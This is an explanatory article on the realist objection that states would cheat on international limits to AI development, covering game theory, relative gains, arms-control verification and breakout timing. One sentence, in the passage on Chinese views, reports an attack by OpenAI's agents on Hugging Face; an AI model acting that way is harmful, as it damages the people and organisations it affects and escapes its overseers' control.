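# Fear of cheating as a realist objection to limits on AI development

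## The objection set out premise by premise

Fear of cheating is one of the main objections to international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) development. Suppose two rival states agree to slow or stop work on more powerful AI. One keeps its word, but the other carries on in secret, and by the time anyone notices, it has a lead that its rival cannot make up. The state that obeyed is then worse off than if neither had signed, so a prudent government should not sign.

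The objection comes from realism, a tradition in international relations whose members explain the behaviour of states mainly by power and the need for security. Opponents of arms control raised similar worries during the Cold War. The argument returned to the newspapers in the summer of 2026, after more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

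### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Realists start from a condition they call anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states and makes them keep their promises. If a builder breaks a contract, the client can go to a court that can enforce its ruling, but a government has no comparable place to turn when a treaty partner breaks its word. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but China and the United States can each veto them. Realists conclude that a state can rely on a rival's promise only as long as the rival has an interest in keeping it.

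In this debate, cheating means breaking a commitment while appearing to keep it, or breaking it before the others can react. The compliant party is the state that keeps to the limit while another cheats.

Game theorists describe the resulting problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each make one choice without knowing the other's. The table below applies it to a limit on AI. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

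| | State B keeps the limit | State B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by keeping the limit and 2 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both cheat and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by keeping the limit.

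This result depends on the ranking. A government that expected uncontrolled AI to destroy its builder along with everyone else would not rank a secret win at 4, and might not want to cheat. The result also depends on the game ending after one round. If players meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves, each can punish cheating in the next round, and keeping the limit can become the better choice. Anyone who uses the dilemma to argue against AI limits has to explain why cheating on AI would go undetected, or why the punishment would come too late.

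### What an AI limit would restrict

Developers train a modern AI model using an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity involved, and also the amount of calculation done. Engineers count this calculation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

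The same chips can run an old model or train a new one, so an inspector who finds a hall full of them still has to work out which they are doing.

Compute is only part of what makes a model capable. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given capability, improves as researchers find better methods. A cap on compute therefore allows stronger models each year unless research stops too. A government can also try to count chips because they are physical objects, but a better method can spread through a published paper or an engineer who knows it.

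The objection is aimed at proposals such as the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far more able than humans at every cognitive task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which is meant for a coalition led by the US and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research into better algorithms. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

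The other is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published in July 2026. It recommends a US-China deal with a verified pause, and in its scenario government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers discussing the launch thought the group expected the deal to collapse eventually, and wanted it because it would give researchers time to make AI systems safe.

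Both groups address cheating. Scher and colleagues write that every party will want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they build their draft around verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that the parties are keeping the rules. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a first measure of what a compliant party might lose, but it dates from 2025 and covers only the time to draw level.

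### The premises

Put as an argument, the objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody enforces the agreement.
2. A party can break it unseen, because
   - (a) a state can hide training;
   - (b) know-how spreads and lowers the compute that a given capability requires;
   - (c) outsiders cannot directly observe what software can do.
3. The cheater can gain something decisive before the others find out.
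4. The compliant party cannot then recover.

Conclusion: obeying a limit is worse than having none.

Premise 1 is general and applies to a fishing treaty as much as to an AI treaty. It proves little on its own, since states keep many agreements that nobody enforces. Premise 2's claim that a party can cheat unseen is also general, but its three grounds concern AI. Ground (a), hidden training, has the closest parallels in past arms control because it involves concealing buildings and equipment. Grounds (b) and (c) raise problems beyond that kind of concealment. If methods improve enough, a cheater needs only a few chips, and an accurate count of the large data centres misses it. If nobody can read a system's abilities from outside, inspectors may examine the right machine and still not know what they have found.

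Premises 3 and 4 are stated generally, but whether they are true depends on the technology. A state that secretly builds ten extra tanks in breach of a treaty gains no decisive advantage. Those who fear cheating on AI usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop that might yield vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years. If that is right, a small secret lead could grow quickly, but it may matter little if progress is slower or the other side can copy the cheater's work.

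The premises describe only what a rival *could* do. The conclusion also depends on how likely the rival is to do it and how bad the result would be, which a government must judge when deciding whether to sign. In the table, each state gets 2 if there is no limit. Under a limit, a state that obeys gets 3 if its rival obeys and 1 if its rival cheats. If we treat these ranks as quantities, purely for illustration, and p is the chance that the rival cheats and gets away with it, then obeying is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. This is better than 2 as long as p is below one half.

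If the 1 is replaced with −10, to represent a loss from which the state never recovers, obeying is worth 3 − 13p, which beats having no limit only if p is below one in thirteen. The more decisive the cheater's gain, the less suspicion it takes to justify staying out. A realist would add that nobody can know p, and that a government with honest intentions today may have a different leader in five years.

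### The dispute of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, revived the argument. One American reply, Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, put premise 2 in its strongest form. It argued that a deal with China "would be unverifiable by its nature" and so would in practice slow only the United States. Its reasons were that an AI system gives off no gases for a satellite to detect, and that no inspector could check companies across a country of China's size under an authoritarian government.

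The satellite point, ground (c), holds against any rule about what software may be able to do. It is weaker against a rule about chips, since large data centres draw a great deal of power, which Scher and colleagues propose to look for. Dossier's historical example is weaker still. It says that under the Paris climate agreement the United States promised quick cuts while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030. On that account China got generous terms but did not secretly break a promise, so the example is an argument against bad bargains and not evidence of cheating.

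In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made his own case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he put a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses at the easy end of the range of possible deals and a full pause at the hard end.

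Amodei accepts much of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants both safety talks with China and continued controls on chip exports.

Beijing was hostile to the September essay for a different reason. The Insider, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading threat narratives and stirring up confrontation. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted in English in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The fear is that a limit would lock in an American lead even if everyone obeyed it. This is a worry about relative gains,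 meaning how much one state gains from a deal compared with its rival.

Chinese officials may also rank the outcomes differently from Amodei. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese companies, short of computing power, believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. A government that doubts the danger sees less to gain from a limit and has less reason to fear the results of its own cheating. Chan does find some signs of growing concern. Xi Jinping spoke of the risk of "loss of control" in July, and Chinese state media covered that month's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

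The clearest defence of verification came from Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who has worked on international rules against money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, grants the problem and points out that it runs both ways: if Beijing suspected American labs of secret progress, it would have "every reason to defect". She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to "make cheating sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly, that compliance becomes strategically rational".

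The table roughly illustrates what she means. A cheater gets 4 if it escapes notice, but only 2 if the other side finds out in time and drops the limit too. Against a rival that keeps its word, cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above one half. If sanctions reduce a discovered cheater's payoff to 0, any chance above one in four is enough to deter it. Under these assumptions, inspectors can miss a good deal of cheating and still deter it, provided that discovery comes early enough for the penalty to hurt. Premises 3 and 4 contradict the condition that discovery comes early enough.

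Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps each would slow or pause when the signs appear. Outsiders might notice one of her signs, an unusual jump in chip use, but they are much less likely to notice another, that AI systems now do most of the research in a rival's laboratory. Amodei's evaluators could see such things at American companies, but as Wagman says, Washington would still not know what Beijing is doing.

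### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI but have announced no limits on its development. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording, which differs mainly in that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

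After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both can accept a promise without inspections partly because neither gave up any AI development to make it.

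At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain AI and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

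## Fear of cheating and fear of relative gains

A government may refuse a limit on AI because it expects its rival to cheat, or because it expects the rival to comply and gain more from the deal. American critics of an agreement with China mostly worry about cheating, whereas the Chinese criticism of Amodei's September essay was about which side would gain more. The two worries are often confused, but they call for different remedies, since inspectors can catch cheating but can't make an unequal deal fair.

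Fear of cheating concerns how likely the rival is to break the deal and how badly that would hurt a state that kept it. Fear of relative gains concerns the terms of the deal. A state with this fear may turn down a deal that would make it richer because the rival would gain more, whereas a state that considers only its absolute gains would sign any deal that left it better off.

### The argument among scholars

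In the 1980s, the scholars who wrote most about cheating were the liberal institutionalists. They accept the realist picture of self-interested states living under anarchy, but think international rules can still help those states cooperate. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, argued that states can set up effective joint controls even with no common power above them. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane made a similar argument a year later. The liberal institutionalists relied mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they saw the fear that the other side would cheat as the main obstacle to cooperation.

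Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, attacked this school as a realist, but first explained how its members expect rules to work. If two states deal with each other repeatedly, one that cheats risks its future gains. If they link several issues, the victim of cheating on one can retaliate on another. Rules also provide information that lets a victim learn of cheating early enough to protect itself, and they make each new agreement easier to negotiate.

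Even the institutionalists doubted that this would work as well for weapons. Lipson, whom Mearsheimer quotes, thought cooperation had poorer prospects in security than in economics because a military betrayal can be swift and decisive. A country that discovers a hidden tariff can raise its own tariffs, but the victim of a surprise attack may be unable to retaliate. Repetition therefore deters cheating only if the victim survives the first betrayal. Anyone who holds premises 3 and 4 of the objection to AI limits is claiming that the compliant party would not recover from that betrayal.

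Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, accused the institutionalists of misreading what realists mean by anarchy. In his view, states fear more than cheating. Because they distrust one another, their basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative position. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

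Mearsheimer names both fears as obstacles to cooperation. He argues that preventing cheating would not remove the fear of relative gains, because a state that gains more from an agreement can turn its advantage into military power without cheating, then use that power to coerce or attack its partner. He makes this argument in reply to the suggestion that states unable to cheat each other would have nothing to fear from each other's growth.

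Mearsheimer's evidence comes mostly from trade and technology. Stephen Krasner studied bargaining over international communications and found that governments were unconcerned about cheating but deeply worried about relative gains. Grieco reached a similar conclusion about American and European efforts to reduce trade barriers, as did Michael Mastanduno about American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These cases involved allies, and nobody expected the winner to attack the loser. If relative gains mattered there, they ought to matter more between the United States and China. But Mearsheimer accepts that fear for survival does not explain the trade cases, and he points instead to commercial motives such as helping national firms beat foreign ones.

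He also remarks that scholars had found little evidence of cooperation failing because of cheating. This counts against the view that cheating is the main reason limits on AI must fail, although the cases he reviews are largely economic and are weaker evidence about arms. Keohane later admitted that he had made a major mistake in giving too little weight to how states divide the gains.

### A worked example

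Grieco put the fear of relative gains into a formula, which in simplified notation is

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two. U is what the deal is then worth to the state.

Suppose a deal brings a state 5 and its rival 8, and having no deal counts as 0. The rival gains 3 more than the state, so the deal is worth 5 − 3k to the state, where k is the weight it gives to that gap. A state that doesn't care about the gap (k = 0) values the deal at 5. The value falls to 2 at k = 1 and to −1 at k = 2. The state refuses the deal when k is above 5/3, even though it knows the rival won't cheat.

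Now suppose a state doesn't care about the gap but has a rival that might cheat. The state gains 5 if the rival keeps the deal and loses 6 if the rival cheats. If p is the chance of cheating, its expected gain from the deal is 5(1 − p) − 6p, or 5 − 11p. The state refuses when p is above 5/11, or about 45%.

Better inspections could make this second deal worth signing. If they cut the chance of cheating from 60% to 10%, the deal's value rises from −1.6 to 3.9. They would not help the state with k = 2, which values its deal at −1 even with perfect verification. That state needs different terms. If the rival hands over 1.5 of its gain, as money or as a concession on another subject, each side gets 6.5, and with no gap between them the state signs whatever its k. At k = 2, any transfer above 0.2 is enough.

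Such a payment helps much less when the state fears cheating. If the rival stops paying the 1.5 once it cheats, the highest chance of cheating that the state will accept rises only from 45% to 52%. A rival that plans to cheat can also promise any payment it likes.

Lieshout found two faults in Grieco's formula. First, it is less strict than Grieco's wording, since a state with a low k will accept a very lopsided deal. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60, and with k at 0.7 the deal is still worth 0.5 to the state, so it signs. Second, the formula leaves out what would happen without a deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will ally with a state that gains far more from the alliance.

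The missing alternative, what each side would gain without a deal, matters a lot for AI. Suppose that without the deal the rival would gain 4 and the state nothing. Refusing is then worth −4k to the state, and the unequal deal is better at every value of k. If instead the state would gain 4 and the rival nothing, refusing is worth 4 + 4k, and the state rejects the same deal once k exceeds one seventh. So a government that thinks it is winning the race can reject terms that a losing government would accept. A government that expects the race to end in disaster for everyone would put a much lower value on refusing, whether it was ahead or behind.

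### Where the two fears meet

The remedies are easy to tell apart in the example because each state has only one fear. A realist state has both, and Mearsheimer says that states fear cheating because the cheat may gain a relative advantage. Suppose a rival gains 10 by cheating while the compliant state loses 6. The gap is now 16, and a state that cares about gaps counts it in addition to its own loss.

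| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Value if the rival keeps the deal | Value if the rival cheats | Highest chance of cheating the state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −6 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −14 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | −22 | 8% |
| 5/3 | 0 | −32.7 | 0% |

A state with k = 1 would sign this deal if it were sure its rival would comply, but it refuses if it sees more than about an 8% chance of being cheated. Concern about relative gains therefore makes the inspectors' job much harder. Fairer terms make the state more tolerant of this risk. If both sides gain 6.5 from an honest deal, the same state will accept a 23% chance of being cheated. The payoffs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the rival gains more than the state does, both when the deal is honored and when the rival cheats.

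Two 1991 replies to Grieco, both summarised by Mearsheimer, addressed how large k is likely to be. Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter when one state might use force against another, and matter less when the technology of war would mean heavy losses for the attacker. Duncan Snidal argued that when many states have roughly equal power, each can protect itself by joining a coalition and need not watch one rival's gains so closely. He conceded that relative gains have important consequences when there are only two states.

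Mearsheimer thought these conditions rare. Nuclear weapons made an attack on a superpower suicidal, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still competed hard for relative advantage. This counts against Powell's view that states care less about relative gains when war is costly, though the two might have competed even harder without nuclear weapons.

Snidal's argument gives little reason to discount relative gains in AI, where the proposed limits depend above all on the United States and China. In Powell's argument, the importance of relative gains depends on how a lead could be used. If a lead in AI would let one country disable the other's nuclear forces or shut down its power grid, k should be high, but it should be lower if the lead mainly brought better software to sell. The same judgement determines how much a state expects to lose if its rival cheats, so a government that thinks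 an AI lead converts easily into force has reason to fear both cheating and an agreement that favours its rival.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states that don't want a conflict arm against each other mainly because of the harm they would suffer if exploited. A state that could withstand a betrayal can wait to see what the other does before reacting. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

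In the worked example, cutting the loss from 6 to 2 lets a state with k = 0 accept a 71% chance of cheating instead of 45%, with no improvement in inspections. In Jervis's best case, being cheated does little harm and a general breakdown of cooperation does a lot. A state then has a reason to keep the agreement going and can survive a breach. Whether a state can survive a breach of an AI limit depends largely on how soon it finds out and how quickly it can respond.

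Jervis also suggests making cooperation more rewarding for the rival, even if all the extra benefit goes to the rival, because the rival is then more likely to cooperate. This is nearly the reverse of Grieco's advice. In a footnote, Jervis says he is assuming that the benefits will not make the rival powerful enough to become a greater threat. That assumption is much harder to defend for an AI limit, because the chips and know-how that one side might offer the other are themselves sources of power.

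### If both sides could see every training run

One way to separate the two fears in the AI debate is to suppose that Washington and Beijing each had a complete, current list of every training run in the world, including who was running it, where, and with how much compute. Neither could then hide a run from the other.

The fear of secret training would disappear, along with most of Dossier's case that an agreement with China is unverifiable. Some fear of cheating would remain, because a government could openly start a forbidden run and try to finish before the other side responded. The list would also not show what a finished model could do, or whether its owner was using it for a purpose the agreement banned.

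Even with complete visibility, fear of relative gains would be almost as strong, and its form would depend on the kind of limit. Under a freeze, whichever country is ahead stays ahead. This is the lock-in that *Global Times* objected to, and visibility would only make it more secure. A ceiling set above both countries' current level has the opposite effect, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the other catches up. Washington could then complain that it had given away its lead to a rival that had kept every promise.

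Countries can benefit unequally from a limit on training even if they all comply with it. A country with more chips can run more copies of existing models, so a freeze on new models may leave it with a growing economic and military advantage. If the agreement caps compute but not research, the country that finds better methods gets more from each permitted training run.

Jervis points out that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other state will not later develop aggressive intentions and the means to act on them. A government that trusted the list completely might still ask which side would be ahead in chip factories or trained engineers if the agreement ended in ten years.

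Other objections have little to do with either fear. Trump opposes any global regulation that would restrain AI, and Chan reports that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. People who hold such views think V in the formula is small or negative, and neither inspectors nor an equal split would persuade a government that sees nothing to gain.

### How the arguments slide in 2026

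Public arguments about a deal with China often begin with the fear of cheating and end with the fear of relative gains. Dossier's article starts with verification, but its Paris example is a complaint about terms. Answering the point about verification would not answer that complaint.

Amodei's position is harder to classify because he calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. Doubts about verification are a reason to think it infeasible. His wish that authoritarian states not build powerful AI first involves both fear of cheating and fear of relative gains. He would want to prevent China from cheating through a secret project during a pause, but also from taking the lead without cheating after the pause expired.

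The chip export controls he supports serve both purposes too. They reduce the computing power available for a covert project, and they keep China behind even if it has no such project. A government that wanted the controls only to guard against cheating could offer to relax them as inspections improved. If it wanted them to preserve a lead, it would have no reason to make that offer, and Beijing would have good reason to think a limit was meant to hold it back.

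Wagman's proposals address conduct, and they would help reduce each government's suspicion of the other's laboratories. They would not resolve the *Global Times* complaint, because even a treaty that punished every breach would keep the United States ahead if its terms froze the American lead.

The United States could make the obvious offer of better chips in return for China accepting a freeze, but a secret project would need the same chips. Washington could sell them more safely if it could see how China used them, so verification might make a fairer bargain possible, though it would not be enough by itself. Selling the chips would also narrow America's lead, and a government that wanted to keep that lead would refuse however good the inspections were.

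## Breakout, detection and response times

The objection's last two premises, that the cheater gains a decisive advantage and that the compliant party cannot recover, both depend on timing. If a breach takes ten years to produce that advantage, the other side has a long time to notice and react, but a breach that takes a month may succeed even against good inspectors.

### The timing condition

Breakout time runs from the start of a violation to the point where it yields a decisive advantage. Detection time runs from the same start until the other side has evidence good enough to act on. Response time runs from that evidence to an answer that restores the compliant party's position. The compliant party can answer a violation only if

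detection time + response time < breakout time

Monitoring must find the violation within the response window, which is breakout time minus response time. If breakout takes twelve months and a response takes five, the window is seven months. Evidence that arrives in the eighth month is too late, even though the cheater is still four months from its goal.

Arms control specialists often distinguish an open breakout from a sneak-out, or hidden breakout. In an open breakout, the violator expels the inspectors and works as fast as it can. Detection time is then close to zero, so the other side can use nearly all of the breakout time to respond. In a sneak-out, the violator conceals the work, and detection may take most or all of the breakout time. Hidden work is often slower, because the violator has to keep it small and avoid purchases that attract attention. A violator can also combine the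 two by hiding the early steps and rushing openly through the last ones.

Detecting a violation takes longer than noticing suspicious activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes how monitoring systems collect data, analysts interpret it, and political leaders then judge whether it shows a violation. A satellite may photograph a new building within days, but a government may take months to agree on the building's purpose. If the response requires allies, they must accept the evidence too. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince many friendly governments.

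### After detection

Fred Iklé, then at the American research institute RAND, argued that arms controllers were too preoccupied with detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he held that the risk of discovery deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", as governments debated how to catch secret nuclear tests under a proposed ban. He argued that a country would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

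*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the reactions to violations that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might abandon the sanctions to protect other policies. He doubted that sanctions would work without military measures.

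Some of those military measures are restorative, in which the injured country rebuilds the position it would have had without the treaty. Iklé saw that this might not deter a cheater, who could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". With punitive measures, the injured country gives up on negotiated restraint and arms itself so heavily that the cheater may end up weaker in the long run. But this is expensive for the injured country and risks a sharper arms race, so a cheater who doubts that its victim will do it has less to fear.

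Response time therefore includes the time a government needs to decide that it will accept the burden of responding. Roberts found that the tools had improved by 2001. The United States had by then joined more than 30 arms control measures, and many of them had their own bodies for handling disputes. But states had little interest in punishing violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, still called the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes". A limit between only two states avoids the problem of indifferent members, but the injured state may have to respond alone.

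### Timely detection as an official standard

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Arms control specialists usually associate this standard with Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, who used it to defend the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

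The standard makes inspectors' job much easier by letting them miss breaches that don't matter, but people have to agree on which breaches matter. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concluded that verification deterred militarily significant secret violations, but not a state stretching a limit slightly to test the other side. It also concluded that the military stand-off of the time made the task fairly undemanding. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and cited a new long-range missile and radar installations. The dispute was partly about how much a given breach was worth to the cheater, which better inspections would not have settled.

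The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, tried to give timeliness a number. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons. They plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. Its 2001 glossary lists these times and its goals for detecting a sudden diversion:

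| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

None of the detection goals in the table reliably leaves time for a response. For metal, the most dangerous form, an inspector could meet the goal exactly and still report the loss about three weeks after the state had finished the weapon parts. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (2014), a research group at the University of Texas, says IAEA inspections aim to warn early enough to prevent the material from becoming a weapon, a standard that the goals for metal do not meet.

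The real margin may be wider than the table suggests. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to move the material and assemble the bomb. The detection goals are also upper limits, so detection may come sooner. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same estimates for making bomb parts, but defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step towards a weapon. This is a better definition, because the cheater's speed determines how quickly the inspectors must work.

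Testing more often to detect cheating sooner also raises the chance of false alarms. According to the 2001 glossary, the agency usually sets the chance of wrongly concluding that material is missing at 5% or less for each statistical test. If inspectors ran one independent test a month at 5%, an honest state would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A government that had to respond within weeks would have less time to rule out such errors.

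### The one-year breakout target for Iran

An agreement can lengthen breakout time as well as shorten detection time through inspections. The 2015 nuclear deal did so by limiting Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The White House defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon if it broke its commitments. It estimated this time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year during the deal's first decade.

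The extra months came from physical limits. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains that Iran could keep 6,104 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and use 5,060 of them for enrichment. Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%. A race to a bomb would take longer with fewer machines and less starting material.

President Obama explained the purpose in an interview reported by WUNC, an American public radio station. If Iran threw out the inspectors and went for a bomb, he said, "we'd have over a year to respond". He could count nearly the whole year as time to respond because Iran would be breaking out openly. To catch a secret enrichment plant, the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* (2016) relied on inspectors who would follow uranium from the mine onwards and could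 visit suspicious sites. It also promised that sanctions would "snap back" if Iran cheated. Sanctions would not have taken the uranium away, so they would have worked only if Iran gave in before it finished a bomb.

A breakout estimate also depends on its end point. The Heritage Foundation's *Is the Obama Administration Misleading Americans* complained that the administration had put Iran's breakout time at over a year in October 2013, then published the much shorter estimate in April 2015. The earlier figure apparently included the time to build a warhead. The same ambiguity affects AI, where the end point might be a forbidden training run or the moment when the cheater has put the new model to work in its laboratories or armed forces.

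Iran's breakout time would have shrunk even if Iran had complied fully with the nuclear deal, because the deal's limits were due to expire. Obama said that by years 13 to 15 it might fall "almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated about ten weeks from year 13 and under three weeks by year 16. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later openly exceeded the limits.

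### How likely detection must be

Inspectors will not always find a violation in time, so a potential cheater has to weigh the chance of being caught. Let q be the probability that the other side detects the violation within the response window. A side's payoff is T if it cheats successfully, C if both sides comply, and P if there is open rivalry with no limit. Assume that a cheater caught in time gets P, because the other side then drops the limit too.

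Cheating is then worth qP + (1 − q)T on average, and complying is worth C. Complying is at least as good when

C ≥ qP + (1 − q)T

which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a successful cheater gains over compliance, and the bottom is the difference between success and getting caught. With T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the answer is 2/4, or 50%. Changing one payoff at a time gives very different answers:

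| Case | T | C | Payoff if caught | Lowest q that makes compliance pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Agreement is worth more to the potential cheater | 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Agreement is worth no more than open rivalry | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Caught cheater also pays a penalty | 5 | 3 | −3 | 25% |
| Successful cheating brings a much larger prize | 20 | 3 | 1 | 89% |
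| Successful cheating brings an overwhelming prize | 100 | 3 | 1 | 98% |

The third case is Iklé's "tails we're even". A state that gets nothing from the agreement loses nothing when the other side ends it, so only the certainty of being caught would stop it from cheating. The last two cases are closer to what people fear from recursive self-improvement. As the gain from cheating grows, the detection rate needed for deterrence approaches 100%, unless the penalty grows too.

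*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American report on short-notice inspections, combines the chance of detection with the value of cheating to the evader. In its framework, inspections can change both. For example, if the threat of a visit forces a cheater to work slowly in small hidden sites, the value of cheating falls as the chance of detection rises.

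The timing condition determines q. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any month, and a response takes five months. If breakout takes two years, inspectors have nineteen months to find the project and an 86% chance of doing so. The chance drops to 52% if breakout takes one year, and to 10% if it takes six months. If breakout takes five months or less, inspectors cannot find the project in time.

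Whether better inspections or a faster response helps more depends on the breakout time. With a one-year breakout, doubling the monthly chance of discovery to 20% raises q from 52% to 79%, while cutting the response from five months to two raises it only to 65%. With a six-month breakout, the faster response helps more, raising q to 34%, while doubling the monthly chance of discovery raises q to 20%. A state therefore gains more from preparing its response in advance when the breakout is shorter.

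### When the game repeats

The same fraction appears in the liberal institutionalists' argument from repeated dealings. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. If both sides always comply, a state's total payoff is

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

If it cheats once and the other side then refuses to cooperate ever again, it gets T in the first round and P in every later one:

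T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that compliance is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

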